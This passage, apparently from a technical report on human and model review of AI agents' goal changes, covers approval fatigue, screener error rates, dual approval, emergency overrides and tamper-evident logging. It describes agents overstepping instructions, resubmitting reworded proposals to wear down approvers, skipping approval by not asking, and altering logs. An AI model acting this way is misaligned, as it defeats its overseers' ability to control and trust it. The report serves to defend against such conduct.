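**Limits on resubmission.** The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built limits how fast an agent can send requests and how many can be pending, merges duplicates, and locks the agent out after repeated refusals. Floods of requests still succeeded in roughly half the trials. Limits protect an attentive approver from being worn down, but they don't make a careless one read the requests, so they may not be enough. If an approver accepts 30% of requests without reading them, an agent that sends three will get at least one accepted 66% of the time.

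After a refusal, the agent should be able to ask again only if the proposal or the recorded facts have materially changed. The layer should count refusals for the whole task, because otherwise a slightly reworded proposal would reset the count. The engineer should also see earlier refusals on the screen, including those by colleagues, so that the agent can't try one approver after another.

Refusing should take one tap and require no explanation. If refusing meant filling in a form or answering to a manager for the delay, the approver would have a reason to accept a doubtful request.

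CISA recommends that employees report login prompts they don't recognize and that security staff investigate the ones employees deny, since a denied prompt may mean that someone else has the password. Similarly, when an approver refuses a goal change, someone could check what the agent had read before proposing it. The security team should do this check, with the log attached automatically, so that refusing doesn't create more work for the approver.

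During an outage, a refusal is still costly unless the engineer can restore payments by hand.

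## Approver workload and the reliability of review

An approver can accept a bad goal change even when nobody has misled her. Suppose the engineer has already answered 60 harmless prompts from coding agents when the payments proposal arrives at 10:22. She may approve it out of habit, or because agents that have been right 60 times are probably right again.

### Habituation and automation bias

Habituation and automation bias can both make review less reliable. With habituation, an approver gives a recurring prompt less attention each time. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion in place of one's own judgement. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), reviewers with this bias stop keeping their own understanding of the task, so they don't notice when the system is wrong. Over time they may also lose the skills they would need to check it. Sending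 fewer prompts should help with habituation, but an approver who sees one request a week can still defer to the system.

The person using an agent is also poorly placed to inspect it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that she has to pursue her own goal through the agent while overseeing it. The engineer wants payments to work, and tapping "approve" looks like the fastest way to get them working.

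Some software practitioners admit that they don't read permission requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 practitioners and a later survey in which 107 people answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because people were describing their own conduct. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, and 63.6% said they do so for requests they didn't expect.

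*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. The reports cover only harm and demonstrated flaws, so they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval goes wrong.

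### An experiment with three ways of asking

Letting people set rules in advance can spare them repeated prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this approach in August 2026 with 113 US adults from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

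One group of 34 people decided whether to allow each action. For a second group of 44, a language model screened the actions first, allowing eight and referring ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The remaining 35 people set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information).

In the preregistered comparison, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with screening (3.2 to 25.8), although this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 on average. Total time, including the time spent writing rules, was not reliably shorter. All three groups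 completed nearly all the necessary actions and felt about equally in control.

Most participants had used their rules to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the overreaching actions came back to them as prompts. In an exploratory analysis not registered in advance, Yan counted their responses to these prompts.

| Group | Overreaching actions shown | Approved |
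|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 238 | 96 (40.3%) |
| Screened by a model first | 308 | 142 (46.1%) |
| Own rules | 199 | 133 (66.8%) |

The comparison in the last row isn't causal, so it doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless. The first two groups saw all seven overreaching actions, whereas a rule writer saw an action only after choosing "ask" for its category. Ten of the 35 rule writers had chosen "never" for private information, so the count excluded the people most opposed to those actions. This selection can't account for the whole gap, because if the rule writers had been asked about the 46 actions that their rules settled and had refused every one, they would still have approved 54%. But the groups also differed in the number and timing of their prompts, and Yan recruited some of the rule writers later, without random assignment, so this design can't show which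 difference mattered.

The first two rows are more useful for judging human review. Participants who decided on everything answered only 18 prompts and spent about eight seconds on each, so fatigue is unlikely to explain why they approved 40% of the overreaching actions. The group with screening knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, yet approved nearly half of them.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since an action can go beyond the task without going against the user's wishes. In the first group, for example, 88% agreed to a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The rule writers' approvals are more worrying. They received 56 prompts for actions they had said beforehand the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

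### What a high approval rate shows

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Both posts treat these high approval rates as a sign that people have stopped reading the prompts.

A high approval rate may well mean that approvers aren't reading requests carefully, but the rate alone can't show this. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are wrong. A careful approver who rejects nine of the ten and accepts everything else has an approval rate of 99.1%. Someone who accepts everything unread has a rate of 100%. The rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the second person lets through ten times as many wrong requests. The approval rate also leaves out people who have stopped using prompts altogether. A quarter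 of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

Researchers can tell careful approval from habitual approval only if they know which requests should have been refused. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, showed a clearly dangerous command in one approval prompt in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

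This is much stronger evidence than the approval rate, but it has limitations. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. Part of the fall to 5% could come from differences between people, since someone who clicks through quickly reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. Even so, fresh reviewers had a catch rate of only 17%, which is too low for fatigue to be the main problem.

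### A wrong request submitted three times

A review that catches most wrong requests can still fail if the agent may ask again. Suppose the engineer catches a particular wrong goal change 60% of the time, and the agent may submit it three times. As with repeated login prompts, one lapse is enough, so the chance that it gets through is

1 − 0.6³ = 1 − 0.216 ≈ 78%

To keep that chance below 5%, she would have to catch 98.3% of wrong requests on each submission.

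The calculation assumes that the three reviews are independent, and they rarely would be. If the engineer refused the change because she knows the router, she will still know it at the next attempt. In the extreme case, 60% of approvers would always catch this change and 40% never would. Sending it to the same approver three times would then get it through only 40% of the time.

Fatigue or persistence instead makes the approver less likely to catch the change each time it is proposed. If her chance of catching it falls from 60% to 50% and then 40% over three proposals, she will miss it at least once 88% of the time. An agent that learns from each refusal how to word the next proposal could have the same effect.

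Developers cap retries for automated reviewers. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's auto mode, the agent has to stop and involve a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A cap of three doesn't affect the figure calculated above, because the change gets through before the cap applies. Banning the agent from resubmitting the same refused proposal does lower the figure.

### Remedies and their costs

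| Remedy | What it should improve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about changes that widen the goal | Fewer prompts, so more attention for each | Misses an easier finishing condition or a dropped duty |
| Group requests into one review | Fewer interruptions, and a view of the combined change | A bad item can hide in a long list, and the agent may have to wait |
| Plant test requests | Shows how many wrong requests people catch | Takes time, and approvers may resent it |
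| Rotate approvers | Less fatigue | A new approver knows less about the task |
| Have a model screen requests | Removes most routine prompts | The model may share the agent's mistakes |

Companies seem to be moving towards asking people for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft wants people to review only higher-impact or uncertain actions, and that Perplexity and Anthropic name approval fatigue as a core weakness.

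Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled why asking about everything can be less safe. The simulated approver catches every dangerous action at first and starts to tire after C reviews. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching one is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, the chance is 50% after 50 reviews and falls to its minimum of 20% after 65. Turan applied this curve to 125 actions that a model had scored for risk. When the approver saw all of them, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42% when the approver saw only the riskiest 64%, even though the software let some dangerous actions through without review. The result follows from the assumed curve, which nobody has fitted to real people. Judging by Anthropic's testers, real approvers start far below 100%.

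Sorting by risk also requires agreement on what is risky. Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles. It labeled 87 of them safe in the "pragmatic" role and 45 in the "cautious" role. Agreement among the three roles was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). For goal changes, the operator should therefore write down which edits widen the goal rather than rely on a risk score.

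*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system that holds back an agent's file changes until the user reviews them together. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interactions than ordinary prompts, with the same 99% success rate. In 11 other tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three stayed on hold for the user to reject. This works only for effects that software can hold back or undo, which excludes an agent having read a password. For goal changes, the approver should be able to refuse one item and accept the rest. Salerno and colleagues add that refusing a single step should be distinct from ruling out a whole approach. For example, the engineer might reject this traffic change but still want a repair.

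**Planted tests** are the only remedy in the table that measures how often approvers catch bad changes. The enforcement layer must never install a planted change, even if the approver accepts it, and nobody should send one during an outage. If an approver catches 12 of 20 planted changes, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. An approver who sees two real goal changes a week would need months to review even 20 planted ones, unless the planted changes outnumbered the real ones. Operators can pool results across a team to assess the process, but they will learn little about any one approver.

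On Turan's curve with C = 25, one person reviewing 100 requests would catch about 56% of the dangerous ones, while two people reviewing 50 each would catch about 87%. These figures depend on the curve being accurate. Rotating approvers also means that a refused proposal can be resubmitted to someone who may not know what was wrong with it. Approvers should change between shifts or tasks, but a resubmitted proposal should go back to the person who refused it.

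### Screening by a model

Model screening became common within a few months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a research preview of auto mode on 24 March, and in August the feature became the default on most of the company's plans for individuals and small teams. A classifier checks each riskier action and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer that OpenAI released for Codex in April. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user under manual approval, compared with three under the reviewer.

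Both developers have published error rates.

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions | 17% | |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | |
| Anthropic: 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | |
| Anthropic: 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | | 0.4% |
| OpenAI: synthetic cases of an agent overstepping | 9.7% | |
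| OpenAI: synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | |
| OpenAI: real requests that users had approved | | 0.9% |

The rows can't be used to rank the two products, since each company used its own cases. The 17% is the most relevant to goal changes because it comes from real overstepping, but with only 52 cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.7% covers running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering raises it to 9.8%, mostly because of cases that the developers considered less serious. Some of the 0.9% may not be errors, since users could have approved those requests without reading them.

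On these figures, screening beats the average person clicking through prompts. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had picked the mode themselves, so part of that difference may reflect who uses which mode. The comparison also relies on a model's grading of the harm.

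The screener may make the same mistakes as the agent, because in both products it comes from the same developer and reads the same vague instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from what the classifier reads, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. In most of the remaining misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. An agent that does so has read too much into the request, and a classifier that allows it repeats the mistake.

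This error is easy to make with a goal change. If the engineer wrote "can we get payments working?" in the chat at 10:15, both the agent and the screener might take it as permission to replace the 09:00 goal.

People and models can also miss the same dangers. In Anthropic's test, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. The numbers are small, but they give little support to the idea that a person will catch what the classifier misses.

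Trębacz and colleagues caution that their reviewer doesn't guarantee security or protect against a model that hides its intentions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include the engineer's traffic redirection. For goal changes, a sensible arrangement is to let a screener reject a proposal or attach a warning, but never approve one. The screener also shouldn't label a proposal "low risk", because an approver inclined to defer would approve it based on the label.

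### Whether goal changes escape the problem

Goal changes are much rarer than tool calls, so approvers may give them proper attention. In the closest evidence, which comes from Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. These are the same people using the same product, so they do push back on some requests. The practitioners' extra care with unexpected requests is consistent with this.

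However, users probably reject plans more readily than goal changes. A plan usually arrives when the user has just set the task and is still thinking about it. Rejecting it does little harm and often means "try another approach", so the 39% may mostly reflect differences of taste rather than dangers that users spotted. A goal change arrives in the middle of the work, perhaps while the engineer is in a meeting, and refusing it may leave customers unable to pay.

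Low volume didn't make review reliable for the participants in Yan's experiment, or for Anthropic's testers at the start of their sessions. Rarity may even make review less reliable. An approver who has accepted 30 goal changes over several months, all of them fine, has little reason to expect that the next will be wrong. If the request also appears on the same phone and in the same style as dozens of tool prompts, she may approve it as reflexively as she approves those.

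Approvers are probably less habituated to requests for goal changes than to other prompts, as long as the requests look different. But there is no good reason to think approvers are less prone to automation bias when reviewing them, since the agent has usually studied the problem for longer than the approver has. Careful review of a goal change also doesn't replace checks on individual commands. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later command.

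An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give people a realistic task with an agent, randomly vary how many tool prompts they answer first (none, 20 or 100, say), and then show them either a legitimate goal change or a wrong one. If people catch as many wrong goal changes after 100 prompts as after none, habituation to tool prompts does not carry over to goal changes. To test for automation bias, researchers could also vary whether the agent recommends the change. They would also have to record how often people refuse legitimate changes, because a person could catch every wrong change simply by refusing them all. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 45% would take about 170 people per group, each judging one wrong change.

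Operators can collect a rougher version of the same data now by logging each approver's decisions on planted goal changes, how many other prompts she had answered that day, and how long she spent on the screen.

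## Who may approve, what is recorded and what rules require

An approver who reads carefully can still lack the authority to accept a change. The payments example has assumed that the engineer is allowed to redirect production traffic from her own account. In many companies she wouldn't be, because a separate team runs production and she can access only the test environment. Her signature on the 10:22 proposal would then pass every cryptographic check but wouldn't give the agent any right to redirect the traffic.

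### Authority over the task and over the systems

The engineer decides what the agent should achieve for her. She can ask for a repair instead of a diagnosis, drop the report or stop the task. The head of the production team (the "production lead") decides what may happen to production, regardless of who asks. Redirecting the traffic falls under both people's authority, so both have to approve it.

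The engineer wrote the ban on changing production, so she can remove it, but removing it doesn't grant a permission she never had. The production lead can allow the redirection but can't excuse the agent from delivering the engineer's report.

| Change | Engineer | Production lead |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the diagnosis to one service | Must approve | Not needed |
| Repair the fault in the test environment | Must approve | Not needed |
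| Redirect production traffic | Must approve | Must approve |
| Finish without a report | Must approve | Needed only if his team was expecting the report |
| Withdraw permission to redirect traffic | Can do it alone | Can do it alone |

The enforcement layer can test for missing authority. Let A_i be the set of effects that approver i may authorise, according to the company's directory. When a change adds effects, the person who set the goal must be one of the n approvers, and

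E_new \ E_old ⊆ A_1 ∪ … ∪ A_n

Each approver should sign the complete record. Two people who each approve half of a change may both miss what the halves do together.

Zhu and Wang leave this problem out of their model, which has one person in authority. They note that combining tasks approved by different people creates conflicts between those people and raises the question of who is responsible for the result. An operator could stay within their model by having a policy service issue one contract after both people have signed it.

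Permission also has to specify which system it covers. In tests by Santos-Grueiro, an agent needed separate permission to publish to staging, a test copy of the live system. After the owner withdrew approval for production, the live system itself, the agent could still publish to staging, but its staging permission did not let it publish to production.

Company policy limits what either approver can accept. Yang proposes a signed stack of five layers: a fixed set of safety rules, the agent's founding mission, the owner's goal, an objective the agent derives from experience, and the current task. A lower layer may narrow a higher one but never override it. Under this scheme, the engineer controls only the current task, so if company rules forbid unreviewed code in production, her approval can't override that rule.

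Sometimes a goal belongs to a group. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a community deciding whether an investment should favour energy output or land preservation. It proposes exploring each goal in a separate branch, using simulations or prototypes, while the agent keeps working under the authorised goal. The group can reject every alternative, and a new goal takes effect only through the group's own decision process, with the reasons recorded. This also helps individuals, since the engineer could ask what a repair would involve without the agent treating her question as a new instruction.

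### Two approvers

Separation of duties means that no single person can both start and complete a sensitive action. Agents complicate this because they submit requests on behalf of whoever set them to work. If an engineer approves her own agent's proposal, she is responsible for both the request and the approval. That is fine for a diagnosis that only she will read, but someone with no stake in her task should also approve a change to production.

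AWS offers a simple confirmation prompt for applications whose user is also the approver, and a workflow that pauses for an outside answer when the reviewer is someone else. It would let agents read data without approval and require one reviewer for low-risk writes. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders would need stricter approval, possibly from several reviewers, but each organisation decides for itself.

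As the Bybit theft showed, a second approver helps less if both people rely on the same information. Let c be the share of bad requests that come with false information that misleads everyone, and let m be the chance that one approver misses any other bad request. If their other mistakes are independent, the share that gets past n approvers is

c + (1 − c)mⁿ

With c = 5% and m = 10%, one approver lets through 14.5% of bad requests, two let through 6.0%, and three let through 5.1%. A third approver helps little because most of the remaining failures come from the shared information.

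The production lead should therefore take the payment failure rate from his own team's monitoring and inspect the repaired version himself, while the engineer compares the proposal with what she wanted. Neither should see the other's answer before deciding, since knowing that a colleague has already approved could tempt them to stop reading.

Requiring two approvers also blocks more legitimate changes than requiring one. People using the consent ledger of Hossain and colleagues refused 14.2% of legitimate requests. If two people refused independently at that rate, together they would block 26%. Operators should reserve the two-approver requirement for changes that extend to someone else's systems or that nobody can undo.

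### Absence and emergencies

If the production lead goes on holiday, he can name a deputy in the company's directory and list the systems and dates the deputy covers. The deputy shouldn't be able to pass the role on. The enforcement layer has to count people rather than roles, because otherwise, if the deputy is the engineer, her single signature would satisfy both requirements. A manager isn't automatically a good substitute, since she may have the rank to approve a traffic change but not know the router.

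Some emergencies can't wait for a second person. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes an audited override, which lets named roles bypass an access rule under conditions the organisation has set in advance, and which leaves a record of each use. For a goal change, the procedure could look like this:

1. The monitoring system, not the agent, shows that the emergency is real.
2. One on-call approver accepts a change whose effects someone can reverse.
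3. The layer notifies the absent approver immediately.
4. The new goal lapses after 30 minutes unless the absent approver or a deputy also accepts it.
5. On the next working day, someone who took no part reviews the decision.

Reviewing a change later doesn't refund a customer whom the system charged twice, so the second step excludes effects that nobody can reverse. Acting alone, the on-call engineer in the payments example could approve returning traffic to the previous version, but not sending customers to an unreviewed version.

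Anyone faking urgency will try to use the emergency approval route because it has fewer checks. Operators should watch how often people use it. If a team declares an emergency every week, its ordinary procedure is probably too slow.

### What to record

After an incident, investigators need to reconstruct what the approvers could have known and what their decision led to. A log entry that reads "goal change approved, 10:25" is nearly useless for this.

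| Entry | In the payments example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| What the approvers saw | Both screens in full, including text that stayed collapsed | Whether an approver had the relevant facts |
| The exact change | The old and new goal records, with their digests | What the agent was entitled to do |
| Who decided, and in what role | The production lead at 10:24 and the engineer at 10:25 | Whether they had the authority |
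| When they saw it | Both phones received the request at 10:22 | How long they had |
| Use of the grant | The layer installed the goal at 10:26 | Whether the approval had any effect |
| What followed | Review at 10:50, redirection at 10:51, result of the test payment | Whether the change did what they expected |

The log should also record refusals, unanswered requests and expired grants. Without them, nobody can tell whether an agent asked several approvers until one agreed.

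AWS advises recording the reviewer's identity, the times of notification and response, the operation, the decision and any escalation. It also advises storing the full context before notifying the reviewer, so that nobody has to reconstruct it later. That context includes the agent's reasoning, and AWS considers it a mistake to show reviewers only the proposed action. The collapsed explanation on the payments screen is a reasonable way to follow this advice.

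A goal change made without approval leaves no entry in a list of approvals. *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, distinguishes two ways that an agent's conduct can diverge from what someone asked for: it may violate a constraint that is present, or a check that should have happened may be missing from the record. The layer can find a missing check by matching each of the goal's revision numbers to a decision. If revision 4 is in force and the log holds decisions only for revisions 2 and 3, someone or something changed the goal without approval.

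### Tamper-evident logs and privacy

A person who approved a bad change, or an agent with access to the log, may want to alter the record. A hash chain makes this detectable. Each entry e_i gets a value computed from the entry and the previous value:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i)

The symbol ‖ means joining the two pieces of text. If someone edits entry 12, its value changes and so does every later one.

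The chain alone doesn't protect against someone who controls the whole log. That person can edit entry 12 and recompute everything after it, or delete the last three entries and leave a shorter, valid chain. The operator therefore has to regularly send the latest hash and the number of entries to a place that the log's administrators can't change. The guarantee of Zhu and Wang's prototype likewise assumes that no attacker can compromise the store of records or the separate reference value that anchors it. A hash chain also preserves entries that were false when written, so each decision should carry the approver's signature.

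Managers could use detailed records to judge approvers' performance. The log shows when approvers worked, how long they looked at each screen, how often they refused and, if the operator plants test changes, how many each person missed. An approver who expects to be judged this way may refuse everything doubtful or avoid the role. In the EU, such entries are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, so the employer needs a legal basis and can't keep them longer than their purpose requires.

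Operators can limit how long approvers stay identifiable without losing the evidence. The chain can hold a digest of the approver's name joined to a random value, while a separate, restricted table holds the name and the random value. Investigators can then look up the approver and check the match. Once the retention period ends, the operator deletes the table row and any signature that would identify her, and the chain stays intact. Without the random value, anyone with a staff list could compute the digest of every name and find the match. Operators can keep reading times and test results for much less time than the decisions.

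### Law, standards and advice

Few of the current documents on agents mention goal changes, and most of the documents are advice.

The clearest reference comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security guidance. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, after contributions from more than 100 experts. The first risk on the list is Agent Goal Hijack, and the recommended safeguards include human approval for actions that have a high impact or change the goal. The ninth is Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, which *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes as confident, polished explanations that mislead operators into approving harmful actions. The list is not legally binding, but an organisation that follows it has to address these two risks together, because the ninth can cause the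 safeguard against the first to fail.

AWS's guidance, which is also advice, covers an agent's operations at every level of risk but doesn't mention changes to its goal. It sorts operations into tiers by type, target and circumstances such as the time of day. Making the finishing condition easier to meet adds no operation, so this sorting would miss it. An operator can cover such changes by treating any edit to the goal record as an operation in the strictest tier. AWS recommends fixed rules for the sorting, because text that misleads the agent could also mislead a language model that rates the risk.

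OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives developers similar advice for authorised cybersecurity work. Before each sensitive tool call, the software checks the target, action, caller's identity and time against a written scope. It refuses access to production and pauses ambiguous or high-risk actions for a person to review. The scope serves much the same purpose as a goal record, but the advice covers actions taken under the scope, not changes to it.

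Singapore's framework is official guidance, not law. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, describes it as a guide for organisations that deploy agents. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*, organisations should, under the framework, limit agents' autonomy and access at the outset and define significant checkpoints that require human approval. A change to an agent's goal counts as a checkpoint only if the organisation defines it as one.

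NIST has no finished rule on goal changes. Its general catalogue of security controls covers two-person authorisation and log protection for any system, and suggests rotating the authorisers to make collusion harder. In February 2026 NIST announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations should identify and authorise agents. The paper invites comments and imposes no requirements.

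**Article 14 of the EU AI Act** is law, but it applies only to high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't impose a general duty to approve each action, and it doesn't mention changes to an agent's goal. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, and only for those, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

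These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that diagnoses a failed deployment would probably not count as high-risk. But a company takes on the duties of a provider if it gives an existing system a new intended purpose that makes it high-risk, and a large enough goal change could do that. EU payment law is narrower but already ties an approval to one exact payment, while no rule yet ties an approval to the exact wording of an agent's goal.

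The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has received proposals in this area. One is an Internet-Draft by Jiang and colleagues at Huawei. Its fourth version is labelled "informational", does not have IETF consensus and does not define a protocol. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them.

The draft addresses changes to a goal more directly than most of the finished documents do. Jiang and colleagues want a verifiable link from the original request to every instruction that later software derives from it, so that an unauthorised expansion is visible. They also call for proof of who made the request, and for explicit consent before high-impact or irreversible actions. If the agent drifts, they want the system to follow a policy, under which it may refuse, reduce the task or ask for confirmation again. They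 warn that in some systems the agent decides when to ask for approval and the receiving service doesn't require it, so the agent can avoid approval by not asking.

### When the approver takes the blame

Suppose the engineer and the production lead approve the change at 10:25, and the repaired version charges thousands of customers twice. Their names are in the log, so the company can say that two people authorised the change. But they had only 13 minutes to review code that neither had written, on a phone screen, while 41% of payments were failing. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that they protect the technology by taking the blame.

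The objection is serious because approvers have performed so poorly when measured. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. If most people miss a danger under the conditions an employer has set up, one person's miss is much better evidence of a problem with those conditions than of carelessness on her part.

The AI Act addresses part of the objection. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The Act doesn't list time, though support would seem to require it. For other systems, the Act leaves this to the employer.

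A good record can also protect the approver. If the screen didn't mention that the repair was untested with live data, she can use the log to prove it. But a lawyer could just as easily use the record against her, since the full payments screen did list this point under "Could not be checked". More complete screens can inform her better, but they also make her easier to blame, even if she had no time to read them. This is a good reason to record how long each approver had, even though it reduces their privacy.

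Without an approver, the agent would change its own goal, and the company would still have to answer for the result, with less evidence of how it happened. It is fairer to divide responsibility in writing beforehand. The operator answers for the screen, the deadline, the staffing and the choice of approver, while the approver answers for reading the request and deciding honestly. She also has to be free to refuse a request or let it expire without penalty, because if refusing would count against her, her signature shows only that she did what was expected.

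Some changes fail this test however well the operator designs the screen, because nobody available can judge them in time. The company shouldn't ask for approval for these changes. For example, if no one on the payments team can assess the repaired version by 10:35, the effect limit should exclude production. The agent can then finish its diagnosis while the people who run production deal with the outage.
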